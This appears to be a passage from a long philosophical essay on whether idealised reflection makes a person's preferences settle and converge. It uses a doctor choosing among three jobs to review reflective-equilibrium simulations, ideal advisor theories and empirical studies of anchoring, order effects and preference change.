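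A second set of simulations tested the objection that this method can justify anything. For each of 30 structures, the program tried all 2,186 possible nonempty sets of starting commitments. In a typical structure, 870 of them led to full equilibrium, but at only 22 different endpoints. Reflection therefore ruled out most outlooks but no single opinion, since in all 30 structures each sentence was accepted at one endpoint and rejected at another. If one of these sentences answered the doctor's question about weekend work, some people would end up accepting the work and others refusing it, all in full equilibrium.

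Freivogel attributes the increase in agreement to systematicity, because few theories are both simple and broad, and people who look for such theories tend to find the same ones. More of the final pairs were compatible when systematicity had a higher weight. But a simple theory can also lead a person to give up judgments that she has good reason to keep. In Freivogel's worked example, someone starts with three judgments about killing one person to save five. She thinks that a judge must not frame an innocent woman to stop rioters from killing five hostages, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and that a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to stop it. She ends with the single principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else. This principle fits her first and third judgments but conflicts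 with the second, so she reverses the second, although many people would sooner look for a better principle.

Rawls hoped for a narrower kind of agreement, in which citizens with different moral outlooks all accept the same conception of justice. In *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, Lohse (2024) adapted the model to people with limited powers of reasoning and simulated this kind of agreement. The results fit Rawls's assumption that each outlook has to support the shared conception, not merely be compatible with it, though Lohse regards them as a benchmark because the simulations are so simplified. Lohse also treats the method as a test, in which a belief is justified if a person could have reached it through such a process, whether or not she did. This is a reasonable use of the model, but it would not tell the doctor what to do, since she could have reached either "family first"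 or "career first".

### Meeting cases one at a time

Beisbart and colleagues assume that a person has every sentence available from the start. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model in which people meet new cases over time. Each case is a list of yes-or-no features. A person's principle consists of a model case and a tolerance, the largest share of features in which another case can differ and still fall under the principle. Some cases also come with an intuition that the person should accept or reject them.

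Suppose the doctor judges jobs by whether they are near home, well paid, respected and interesting. Her model job has the first three features but is dull, and her principle is to accept jobs that differ from it in at most one feature. She then hears of a job that is well paid, respected and interesting but far away. It differs from her model in two features, so her principle excludes it, but she feels that she should accept it. She can ignore the feeling, postpone the case, tolerate two differences or change her model job. If she makes the model job either interesting or far from home, the new job will differ from it in only one feature, and her principle will allow it.

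This choice affects how she judges later cases. Suppose she next considers a job that is near home, well paid and interesting but not respected. If she made her model job interesting, the new job differs from it in one feature, and she accepts it. If she moved her model job away from home, the new job differs from it in three features, and she rejects it.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model so that everyone reaches equilibrium, which makes equilibrium an assumption rather than a finding. Once a person has classified a case, she never reclassifies it, and she can change her principle only in ways that fit her earlier decisions. If she puts a case off, she loses her intuition about it and follows her principle when it comes up again. They wanted to know whether people who settle would settle on the same principle. People would rarely agree by chance, because five features allow 128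 possible principles (leaving out those that accept or reject everything).

In the simulations, groups of ten people reflected separately. When an intuition conflicted with their principle, some people mostly changed their model case, some mostly changed their tolerance, and others picked a response at random. Groups that started with different principles ended with nearly ten different principles on average. Groups that started with a single shared principle ended with fewer, but the number rose with the share of cases that came with intuitions, because each conflict gave people another chance to respond differently. Those who mostly changed their tolerance agreed most often, because they had fewer options, but some of them became so strict that they accepted no cases.

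The groups did best when everyone had the same starting principle, the same habits of response, the same ranking of features, the same number of intuitions and the same order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people would rarely share so much. They also tried giving the intuitions a pattern, so that a case could seem acceptable only if it had one key feature. The pattern helped the simulated people agree when few cases came with intuitions, but made no visible difference when more than a tenth of cases did.

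Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that even people who share a principle, all their intuitions and the order in which they consider cases may reach different equilibria. This counts against path independence as well as agreement, because ten such people could equally be one person who reflects ten times. However, the model probably exaggerates the problem because no one in it can revisit a case. The doctor could reconsider the job she rejected and find that she would now accept it. Revisiting cases might bring some of the paths back together, but it might also keep her from ever settling, which is why Baumgaertner and Lassiter left it out.

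They suspect that people would agree more if they talked to one another. Judges, for example, must follow earlier rulings on the same subject, and a philosophy teacher may tell students which answer to a thought experiment most people accept. The 2023 model includes neither conversation nor precedent, so this is a conjecture, though a plausible one. Precedent would not restore path independence, because the view everyone came to share would depend on which case the first judge happened to hear.

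### What the models leave out

The simulated people have opinions but no drives. They don't get hungry or reverse their plans when a reward comes close. In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, every commitment also has the same strength, so the doctor's view about her children counts for no more than her view about the journals. Beisbart and colleagues say strengths would be easy to add. Adding them would matter, because many people resolve conflicts by giving up whatever they hold least firmly.

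A person's values also change only through the process itself. However long the doctor reflects, the model compares her commitments with the ones she started with, and she gives simplicity the same weight. She can't acquire a new concept, because that would require a sentence outside her pool. The people in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations do meet new cases, but these are always described by the same features.

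None of these studies tests whether people's final preferences satisfy the axioms of rational choice. Beisbart and colleagues require commitments and theory to be logically consistent, which is a different condition. Baumgaertner and Lassiter check only whether someone accepts two cases that differ in every feature. None of the simulations includes choices between lotteries, so they don't show whether reflection leads people to satisfy independence or continuity.

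But we can put the doctor's circle of jobs into the first model. The pool consists of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", rejecting a sentence means holding the opposite preference, and the arguments rule out circles. Her three commitments then contradict one another. With the original weights, she adopts two of them at random as her theory and reverses the third. She ends up ranking the jobs ABC, BCA or CAB, with a score of 0.928. Her preferences are now transitive, but only because we made transitivity one of the fixed arguments, which she can't question.

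She also hasn't reached the highest-scoring state. If she kept only her preference for A over B and had no view on the other two pairs, she would score 0.956. Even with the weights that Freivogel used, this would narrowly beat a full ranking, which would score 0.950. By the model's standard, the doctor would do best to give up two of her three preferences, but a rational agent has to be able to compare every pair of jobs.

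## Who specifies the ideal conditions of reflection

In the computer models, programmers chose which sentences a person could consider and how much simplicity counted, and their choices affected the conclusions she reached. Someone has to make similar choices before we can say where an actual person's reflection would lead. Rawls wanted the person to be calm. Brandt wanted her to picture the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly. Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, she would be more like the person she hopes to be. These conditions could lead the doctor to different conclusions. If she pictures her daughter's face every time she thinks of a missed bedtime, she may give her family more weight than she would in a quiet office with a list of pros and cons.

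Even with a proof of convergence, she would still have to decide which conditions to use, because the conditions determine the rule by which she revises her views. Let w again be the weight she gives to family. Suppose she follows the rule w′ = 0.5w + 0.3 with vivid pictures and w′ = 0.5w + 0.1 in the quiet office. Both rules are contractions, so each leads to a single endpoint from any starting weight. The endpoint is 0.6 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second, so she ends up caring most about family with the pictures and most about status in the office.

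The claim that a person's choices would converge on those of a rational agent is incomplete until someone describes the conditions of reflection. A defender who wants a single answer must show either that one description is right for that person or that all reasonable descriptions would lead her to the same choices.

### The ideal advisor

Some philosophers define a person's good as whatever she would want if she were fully informed. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post co-written by crazy88, explains a problem with the simplest version of this view. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and doesn't want to look it up. Similarly, the doctor ought to visit the village before she decides, although a doctor who knew everything about the village wouldn't bother.

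Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by turning the informed person into an advisor. On his account, a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors in reasoning or in choosing means to his ends. So the doctor's informed self considers the actual doctor, who has circular preferences and doesn't know how often the village doctor is on call, and forms a wish about what that woman should want, rather than picking a job for herself. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) called accounts of this kind ideal advisor theories. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) says part of their appeal is that they tie a person's good to her own motivations. Without such a tie, she could ask why she should take any interest in her good.

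David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should want to improve on the desires people already have. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) sets out Enoch's objection using the example of a watch. We put a new battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would always be right and we would not have that reason to change the battery. Similarly, if the doctor's desires determine what is good for her, there is no independent answer that better conditions could help her find.

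Sobel replies that the purpose of information is instead to make sure the person choosing responds to each option as it really is. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would have them cleanse their palate between flavours, and would vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoiled the first. The tester doesn't need any view about which flavour should win. This is a good defence of giving the doctor accurate information about the three jobs, but less obviously of making her calmer or more sympathetic, since those changes may affect how she responds to facts she already understands.

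### Whether fully rational people would want the same things

If all fully rational people wanted the same things, it would matter much less whose reflection we consulted. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that a person has a reason to do something if she would want to do it in her circumstances were she fully rational. A fully rational person has the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made her desires more coherent and unified, much as in reflective equilibrium. Smith thought that all fully rational people would converge in their desires about what to do in any given circumstances. This is a version of what we have called agreement, and it would also give path independence, because the doctor would be fully rational at the end of either order of reflection.

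Smith allowed for differences in taste by treating tastes as part of a person's circumstances. Someone who likes wine and someone who likes beer may have reason to go to different bars, but they can agree that people should go where they will enjoy the drinks.

Sobel doubted the convergence claim in a 1999 paper, *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* One difficulty is deciding what counts as a circumstance. If the doctor's love of status counts, like a taste for wine, everyone might agree that a doctor who loves status should take the hospital job. But this wouldn't settle whether she should go on loving status. If her love of status doesn't count, Smith's claim implies that enough reflection would lead people who love status and people who love family life to want the same thing. Coherence gives us no reason to expect that, since Street's Caligula is perfectly coherent.

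Smith's evidence was that moral argument has sometimes ended deep disagreements, such as the one over slavery. That gives some reason to hope that people will converge on moral questions. But people who agree that slavery is wrong still choose very different careers, often after long thought.

### One mind and many lives

Railton's advisor has to know what each life open to the doctor would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. As the post by crazy88 explains, he relies on the premises that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. L. A. Paul supports the first premise with decisions such as becoming a parent, where people can't properly imagine the new life in advance. The second also seems plausible. An advisor who had spent thirty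 years in the village would bring its habits and loyalties to the hospital, so she would not experience it as a doctor fresh from medical school does.

The advisor could try to avoid this by forgetting each life before she starts the next, and recovering all the memories at the end. Sobel gives two reasons to doubt that this would work:

- Remembering a life is different from living it. At the end, the advisor would judge the hospital years from a point of view that she didn't have while she was living them, so she might misjudge them.
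- The process might drive her mad. We could require her to stay sane, but perhaps nobody who resembled the doctor closely enough to advise her would come through it sane.

Sobel adds that an advisor accustomed to near-perfection might see the doctor's ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. He also notes that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has a different advisor for each moment of her life, and these advisors may disagree. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general worry that full information removes limits that help shape how people value things. For example, the doctor may treasure an evening with her children partly because she will not have many more such evenings.

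A defender can answer most of this by no longer requiring one mind to judge every life perfectly. The LessWrong post suggests a parliament instead, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Several versions of the doctor develop along different paths, then vote and trade with one another. None has to forget anything or remember a life she didn't lead. The post accepts that no member could compare her own life with all the others, which might rule out using the parliament to define the doctor's good. But it argues that a parliament could still give us a roughly accurate idea of what the doctor values. This seems right, because people compare houses and holidays well enough without perfect memories of either.

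However, a parliament needs members and a voting rule, and both can affect the result. Suppose it has three members, each of whom has spent twenty years in one of the jobs:

| Member | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked at the hospital | A | B | C |
| Worked at the clinic | B | C | A |
| Worked in the village | C | A | B |

Each member's ranking is transitive, but the members prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one, so the parliament has the same circular preferences as the doctor. If a second member from the hospital joined and voted like the first, A would beat B and tie with C, so no job could beat A. If a second member from the village joined instead, no job could beat C.

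The members could also report how strongly they felt, but someone would then have to decide how to compare those reports. The post itself warns that if most of the doctor's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could let insane members make the decision.

### Whether the advisor still speaks for the person

Rosati doubts that the advisor's wishes would have any authority over the actual person. One of the two arguments Norlin (1995) describes in a review of her paper is that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and her advisor may care about other things. For example, the advisor needs empathy to understand how people feel when a friend keeps pointing out their faults, but a person who has no empathy may be unmoved by what her empathetic advisor wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order a chocolate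 pie just because an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it.

Rosati's second argument is that the advisor may be impossible to imagine coherently. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of determined insensitivity also means choosing which of one's feelings to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, the advisor would have to change her character so completely between them that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

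Norlin notes that Rosati doesn't prove that such an advisor is impossible, and that her arguments apply only to one who knows everything about the options. A defender can instead propose an advisor who knows only what the actual person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of distress and aware of the available information. A doctor who has visited the village, talked to its staff and slept well is still recognisably the same person, and the actual doctor would have good reason to listen to her advice.

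This answers Rosati, but it raises a problem for anyone who hopes that long reflection will produce coherence. After a good night's sleep, the doctor may still have all three circular preferences. After ten thousand years of thought she might have none of them, but she would have much less in common with the woman who has to choose a job. The defender needs a period of reflection long enough to resolve the conflicts but short enough that the same person is still making the choice, and such a period may not exist.

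Rosati also objects that these accounts identify a person with her present motives, so they can't help her decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. If the doctor wishes she cared less about status, her advisor can take that wish into account.

But there may be a limit to what the advisor can usefully recommend. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the advisor can't want the doctor to want something if wanting it would be irrational for her. Whether a desire is rational for the doctor depends on how she could acquire it, and so on what the advisor could reliably tell her. If the doctor could learn why the village is worth choosing only by spending thirty years there, the advisor may be unable to explain it to her.

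### Circularity, indeterminacy and passivity

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was once inclined to think that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of her would value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors, and can't explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies, but the being tells him this would be a terrible mistake. The being may have discovered something precious or lost touch with everything he cares about.

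His more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. If his idealised reflection includes the novel, he should be an egoist, and after reading it he would agree. If it leaves the novel out, he should remain an altruist. Carlsmith's first problem, circularity, arises when we try to say which procedure is the right one:

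1. Some ways of changing a person's values, such as brainwashing, don't count as idealised reflection.
2. If idealised reflection determines what she should value, we can't pick out the right procedure by checking whether it leads to the correct values.
3. The facts don't pick one out either, so the choice must depend on her attitudes, either as they are or as they would be after idealised reflection.
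4. Her present attitudes may conflict, and by her own standards she may be wrong about which procedure to trust.
5. Her idealised attitudes depend on which procedure she goes through, and that is what we were trying to choose.

Premise 3 is the one to question, because full information seems to be a neutral condition. Carlsmith finds it the most attractive candidate but doubts that it would be enough. SuperReasoner, for example, knew every fact about cake and fruit and still had no formula for choosing between them. For premise 5, we could look for a procedure that a person would endorse after going through it, but this test is too easy to pass. If someone brainwashed the doctor into caring only about paperclips, she might well endorse the brainwashing afterward, because she would believe it had shown her how much paperclips matter.

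Carlsmith's second problem is indeterminacy. Even if we agree that the doctor should have full information, she has to acquire it in some order, and the order may affect what she ends up valuing. Her preferences about how to reflect may also depend on the weather, her breakfast or the last book she read. If we ask her which of these moods represents her real plan for working out her values, her answer may depend on her mood too.

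Even if reasonable procedures don't all lead to roughly the same place, Carlsmith thinks they might agree in part. He doubts, for example, that many of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did. Reasonable procedures might all lead the doctor to reject a fourth job with worse pay, longer hours and no prestige. But she could reject that job after a minute's thought, and the procedures might still disagree about the other three.

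Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, suggested in a comment on the essay that people could proceed in small steps, approving each one before taking it. The doctor might first get some sleep, then find out about on-call hours, then decide whom to ask for advice. This avoids the leap to a galaxy-sized brain, and Carlsmith calls it reasonable. But Christiano admits that even simple early steps involve value judgments and can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Under the snowball rule, a shift of 0.01 in the doctor's weight for family determined everything that followed.

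The third problem, passivity, arises when someone treats her idealised self as an authority to obey. Suppose the doctor believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and she then gets full information. She now has to predict her own decision in order to make it, so she can keep asking what she should do forever. Carlsmith notes that some versions of the view escape this loop, such as those that rely on desires that arise without a decision. But he concludes that idealised selves are at most advisors, whom a person may choose to follow or ignore. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might turn out to be a monster like Voldemort, Carlsmith thought that the friend could reject that self.

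The doctor can end her reflection by deciding, so the passivity argument doesn't show that reflection would fail to settle. But where she ends up then depends on that decision as well as on her reflection, and she may have been free to decide otherwise.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

When the doctor chooses the conditions under which to reflect, she is already expressing preferences about her own preferences. Suppose she decides to trust what she wants on a quiet Sunday over what she wants on the evening of her daughter's school concert. She may say that she thinks more clearly on Sundays. That is a good reason to trust her Sunday judgment about how often the village doctor is on call. But the concert may be a better guide to how much her daughter matters, and she can't determine from the facts which occasion to trust. Joe had the same difficulty with the mirror and the cafeteria.

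Watson's doubt about the authority of second-order desires applies here too. According to Sobel, Smith also argued that accounts that base reasons on desires can't justify favoring second-order desires over whichever desire is strongest.

The wish to be consistent raises the same doubt. In another essay, Carlsmith considers the idea that people should make their values consistent because they happen to want consistency. If that is the only reason, consistency is one value among many, and a person should weigh it against the others. The doctor might then accept a small inconsistency if removing it meant giving up something she loved. Yet philosophers usually treat consistency as a requirement that nothing can outweigh.

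The need to specify ideal conditions is a serious problem for the claim that reflection leads to coherence. If the conditions require a person to make her preferences consistent, she will become coherent if her reflection reaches an end point, but only because someone wrote coherence into the conditions. If the conditions don't require this, she will become coherent only if she wants coherence more than whatever she has to give up for it.

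### Algorithms that help people reflect

Some economists have proposed more modest conditions that an actual person could meet. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, want to build software that helps people choose as they would on their most considered judgment, given the information they could have had at the time. They take the term "reflective equilibrium" from Rawls, but apply it to single decisions rather than to a whole set of principles and judgments. For a person in situation X, D(X) is the decision she makes and D\*(X) is the one she would make on careful reflection. Her error is

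ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X)

Suppose Anna and Ben each save 3% of their salaries. On reflection Anna would save 8%, so she saves 5 percentage points too little. Ben is about to be evicted and on reflection would save nothing, so he saves 3 points too much. If their employer enrols everyone at 8% and neither opts out, Anna's error disappears, but Ben now saves 8 points too much. Ludwig and colleagues argue that economists who recommend such defaults assume that people mostly err in the same direction, while those who would leave people alone assume that the errors are close to zero. Ludwig and colleagues would rather help each person find her own D\*, the choice she would make on reflection.

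Their model is Save More Tomorrow, a savings scheme that Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described in 2004. A financial consultant offered to discuss retirement saving with 315 employees, and 286 were interested. Of those who met him, 28% raised their contributions immediately, 56% arranged to raise them at their next pay rise, and 16% did neither. People given individual advice chose differently from one another, as we would expect if they had different preferences, but these figures don't show that each chose what she would have chosen on careful reflection.

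The consultant also influenced what the workers considered. His software usually recommended the highest contribution the plan allowed, but he had noticed that the average worker gave up and did nothing after hearing that recommendation. So unless a worker seemed willing to save much more, he limited the suggested increase to 5%. This was sensible, but a consultant with a different limit might have led the same workers to different considered judgments.

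An algorithm's designers would have the same kind of influence. Ludwig and colleagues suggest that software could warn people about common errors, such as spending more on a failing project because they have already spent so much. In one study, 85% of students said they would pay to finish a plane when a competitor had already built a better one. When the question left out the earlier spending, most said they would not. The advice Ludwig and colleagues got from a language model was to ignore the money already spent, and most people would probably accept that. But suppose the doctor wants to stay at the hospital because it trained her. The software might warn her about the same error, although she thinks of her motive as gratitude.

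Even a program that only asks questions can affect the answers through its wording. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that people like a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the probabilities are identical.

Ludwig and colleagues propose checking whether users have reached equilibrium by giving a small random sample of them further suggestions and new ways of seeing the decision. Users at equilibrium should be less likely to change their minds. The test is useful, and Joe would fail it if he still took whichever food was at the front. But a stubborn person could pass without having reflected at all. Researchers would also have to decide which suggestions to try, since almost anyone might change their mind under enough pressure. Ludwig and colleagues call the method imperfect and hope others will find better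 ones.

Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*, objects that Ludwig and colleagues' test covers too short a time. A person may stand by a decision under every new framing this month and still regret it years later. Ludwig and colleagues exclude such cases by definition, since they hold that later events or changes in preferences don't show that the person chose badly at the time. That is fair for judging whether the person made a mistake given what they knew. But Nagaraj asks which judgment should count when we want to know whether the person is better off, and gives the example of a seventy-year-old who realises that a choice that once passed his reflective test has not survived time and experience.

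Nagaraj broadly supports the proposal and tried it in a small simulation. He programmed one AI agent to be biased towards a luxury car, against its "reflective" preference. General advice to be practical didn't overcome the bias, but a reminder to consider its own values did. We can learn little about people from this, because he had given the agent a reflective preference to return to. He also notes that people tend to regret decisions less when they feel the decisions were their own, so a person's later regret may depend partly on how much help she had.

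Suppose the doctor chooses the village at 35, after the software has tested her decision in every way its designers could think of, and at 70 she wishes she had chosen the hospital. By then she knows how the village years turned out, but she may have forgotten how much she wanted to be at home while her children were small. To say whether she was right about the job at 35 or at 70, we would have to decide whether ideal conditions include the knowledge people gain with age or the feelings they lose.

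## Reasons to expect that preferences will not settle

The doctor who chose the village at 35 and regretted it at 70 may only have learned how her years there turned out. But she may also have come to want different things, and if people's wants keep changing, reflection won't end even under perfect conditions. Psychologists and philosophers have given several reasons to expect this. Some of their evidence counts against settling, while the rest suggests that preferences do settle but that chance determines where, which counts only against path independence.

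### Values built around an arbitrary number

If people construct many of their preferences while they choose, accidents of the moment could affect the result. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) tested this in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy at that price. The digits are in effect random and have nothing to do with wine or keyboards, but students with high ones offered far more:

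| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Ordinary wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Still, more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the ordinary one. They seemed to know how the products compared, but not how much money any of them was worth.

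In another experiment, people listened to an unpleasant noise. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. They all then said how much they would want to be paid to hear the noise for different lengths of time. Everyone wanted more for longer noises, but people who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. The gap did not close as they heard more of the noise. When people bid against one another in groups, the bids within each group moved closer together, but towards that group's starting price.

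Suppose the doctor is still deciding how much salary a weekly hour with her family is worth, and her accountant asks whether it is worth $3,000 a year to her. She thinks it is worth more and settles on $4,000. If he had said $8,000, she might have settled on $6,000. Either way, she applies her rate consistently for the rest of her life. She takes the clinic job at the lower rate and the village job at the higher one.

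Later experiments suggest the effect is usually smaller than this. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a modest difference that could have been due to chance. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only weak effects with ordinary goods. People may also resist a random number better when they are choosing something as important as a career, though they have less practice at pricing careers than wine.

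Ariely and colleagues also found that people stuck to the values they had formed. This is evidence that preferences settle, but each person settled on values shaped by an arbitrary starting point. The doctor could try to correct for this once she learned that the accountant had picked his figure at random. But she would need to know what rate she would have chosen if he had not mentioned one, and she may never have had a preferred rate of her own.

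### The order in which people meet cases

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) found that the order of moral cases affected moral philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, even though moral philosophers spend their careers comparing cases and principles. They compared philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities, using pairs of familiar cases such as diverting a runaway trolley and pushing a man in front of it. People who judge the pushing case first tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly.

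Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked the philosophers about general principles, such as whether it is worse to harm someone as a means to saving others than as a side effect. The order in which the philosophers had seen the cases affected which principles they endorsed. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, because people are supposed to use their principles to correct unreliable judgments. If the same arbitrary factor has affected both the principles and the judgments, they may fit together so well that nobody notices a problem.

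In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about variants of each case and other ways of describing it. The study included a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When Tversky and Kahneman first used this problem in 1981, 72% of people chose a programme that would save 200 for certain over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When the same programme was described as one under which 400 would die, only 22% chose it. Philosophers in the 2015 study were as susceptible to such changes of wording as other academics. The delay made no difference, and neither did expertise in the problem itself or a stable opinion beforehand.

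These results are compatible with most philosophers having settled views. If 70% of those who see the cases in one order approve of an action, and 55% of those who see them in the other order do, the order need have changed the answers of only 15 people in a hundred. The delay was also short, and each participant saw the cases in only one order, so nobody could discover that the other order would have led them to a different answer.

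A person with more time could discover that her opinions depended on the order in which she considered the cases, and she would probably dislike that. She could then go through the cases in reverse or compare them side by side. This is the best reply to the evidence on order, and it should work for two trolley cases. It becomes harder with more material, because ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders. She can also hear an argument for the first time only once, and what she concludes then may affect how she hears the rest. If different orders lead her to different answers, she still has to decide between them.

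### Answers that change from one week to the next

The Cornell students in Benjamin and colleagues' experiment revised their choices after a program pointed out conflicts. People also change their answers without such prompting. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The researchers wanted to know what an AI system that learns from people's moral choices should do if those choices change.

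Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, described by eight features such as the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and the patients in a new random order so that people would not recognise them. In one hard pair, patient A had waited nine years for a kidney, had two dependent children and no convictions, and would gain ten years of life and be able to work 40 hours a week after the transplant. Patient B had waited seven years, had four dependent children and two convictions for violent crime, and would gain fifteen years of life and be able to work 30 hours a week. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart.

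On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their usual answer 34% to 38% of the time rather than 50%, because whichever answer came up more often would count as the usual one. So 20% is more than half the coin-toss rate, although most answers stayed the same even for the hardest pairs.

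An occasional different answer could be a slip. To look for deeper changes, Keswani and colleagues used each person's choices in a session to estimate how much weight she gave to each feature. They then applied the estimates from two sessions to 10,000 random pairs of patients and calculated

stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two sets of weights picked the same patient in 85% of pairs, and chance alone would produce 50%, the stability would be 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. Stability was slightly lower for sessions further apart. The researchers then divided people at the median on both measures:

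| Answers to repeated pairs | Estimated weights | People | How their decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | The same, though they began with more features |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Kept using many features but changed their weights a good deal |

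People changed their answers more often when a pair was difficult according to their estimated weights and when they used more features, and somewhat more often when they thought for longer. Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes were not just random noise. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a small random error is most likely to change an answer when the two patients are nearly tied. Errors would also distort the estimated weights, which are based on only 60 choices.

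Attempts to predict people's choices give better evidence of real change. If a person's answers varied only at random around fixed weights, predictions based on one session should be equally inaccurate a day later and a week later. In three of four tests, predictions for the 153 people who were less steady on both measures got worse as those people made more choices. But growing fatigue and carelessness could produce the same pattern.

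Keswani and colleagues accept that they can't tell from choices alone why people changed. Someone who relies more and more on one feature may be tired of reading the other seven, or may have worked out what she thinks matters. In the second case, her later answers are the ones to trust, and reflection has led her to a settled view. The experiment also lasted at most two weeks and concerned hypothetical strangers. It supports the modest conclusion that people's moral choices are least stable where several considerations conflict, as they do for the doctor.

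### Risk over the years

Economists and psychologists have tracked people's attitudes to risk, which affect the gambles they accept, over long periods. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (2018), Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch reviewed the evidence and concluded that these attitudes are moderately stable but change in systematic ways. People tend to become more cautious as they grow older. Economic crises and disasters can change their attitudes for a long time, while fear or stress can change them briefly.

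Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from about 579,000 people. Self-reported attitudes to risk were more stable than choices in experimental gambles, and stability varied with age and the kind of risk. Different measures agreed poorly. So when a person's choices between gambles change, she may have a steady attitude to risk that gambles measure badly, or she may have no single attitude to risk.

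Studies that find preferences to be highly stable can still hide change. Researchers usually report a correlation, which shows whether people keep their places relative to one another. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would be 1 even though everyone had changed.

A defender can fairly reply that ageing and fear are not reflection. The claim is that thinking would settle a person's preferences, even if changes in her body or a recession in her country could still alter them. Idealised reflection can leave out hormones and recessions, but it is harder to leave out experience, because a person often needs experience to know what she is choosing between.

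### Experiences that change what a person wants

Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* (2023) distinguishes changes of preference that depend only on information from fundamental changes. In a fundamental change, a person comes to want something different without having learned anything about what she already wanted. A child who hopes to be a firefighter and grows up to prefer tax accounting has probably changed in this way.

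One fundamental change can also force others. Suppose the doctor ranks her jobs C, A, B, and a bad winter in the village makes her prefer B to C. She still prefers C to A and A to B, so she has a new circle and has to reverse one of those two preferences as well. Consistency does not determine which. Strohmaier and Messerli note that a threatened violation of transitivity can itself cause people to change their preferences.

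L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned any other way and also change what she cares about. One of Paul's examples is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say they love it and would never go back, but they are vampires now, and you can't tell whether to trust their enthusiasm. Having a child is a more common case, since someone who feels little interest in children may become devoted to her own. Emigrants' values also tend to move towards those of their new country, according to research by Anat Bardi mentioned in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021).

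The doctor choosing between the village and the hospital may be in this position. If thirty years in either place would make her love it, she would come to prefer whichever one she chose. Her settled preference would then depend on the choice that reflection was supposed to help her make.

She could avoid this by reflecting before she tries either job and refusing any experience that might transform her. Her preferences might then settle, but without her knowing what it is like to be either doctor. Paul suggests choosing instead by asking whether one wants to discover who one would become. That may be a good way to decide about parenthood, but it does not ensure that preferences settle, because a person who valued discovery enough would always have a reason to change again.

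### Steps that each seem right

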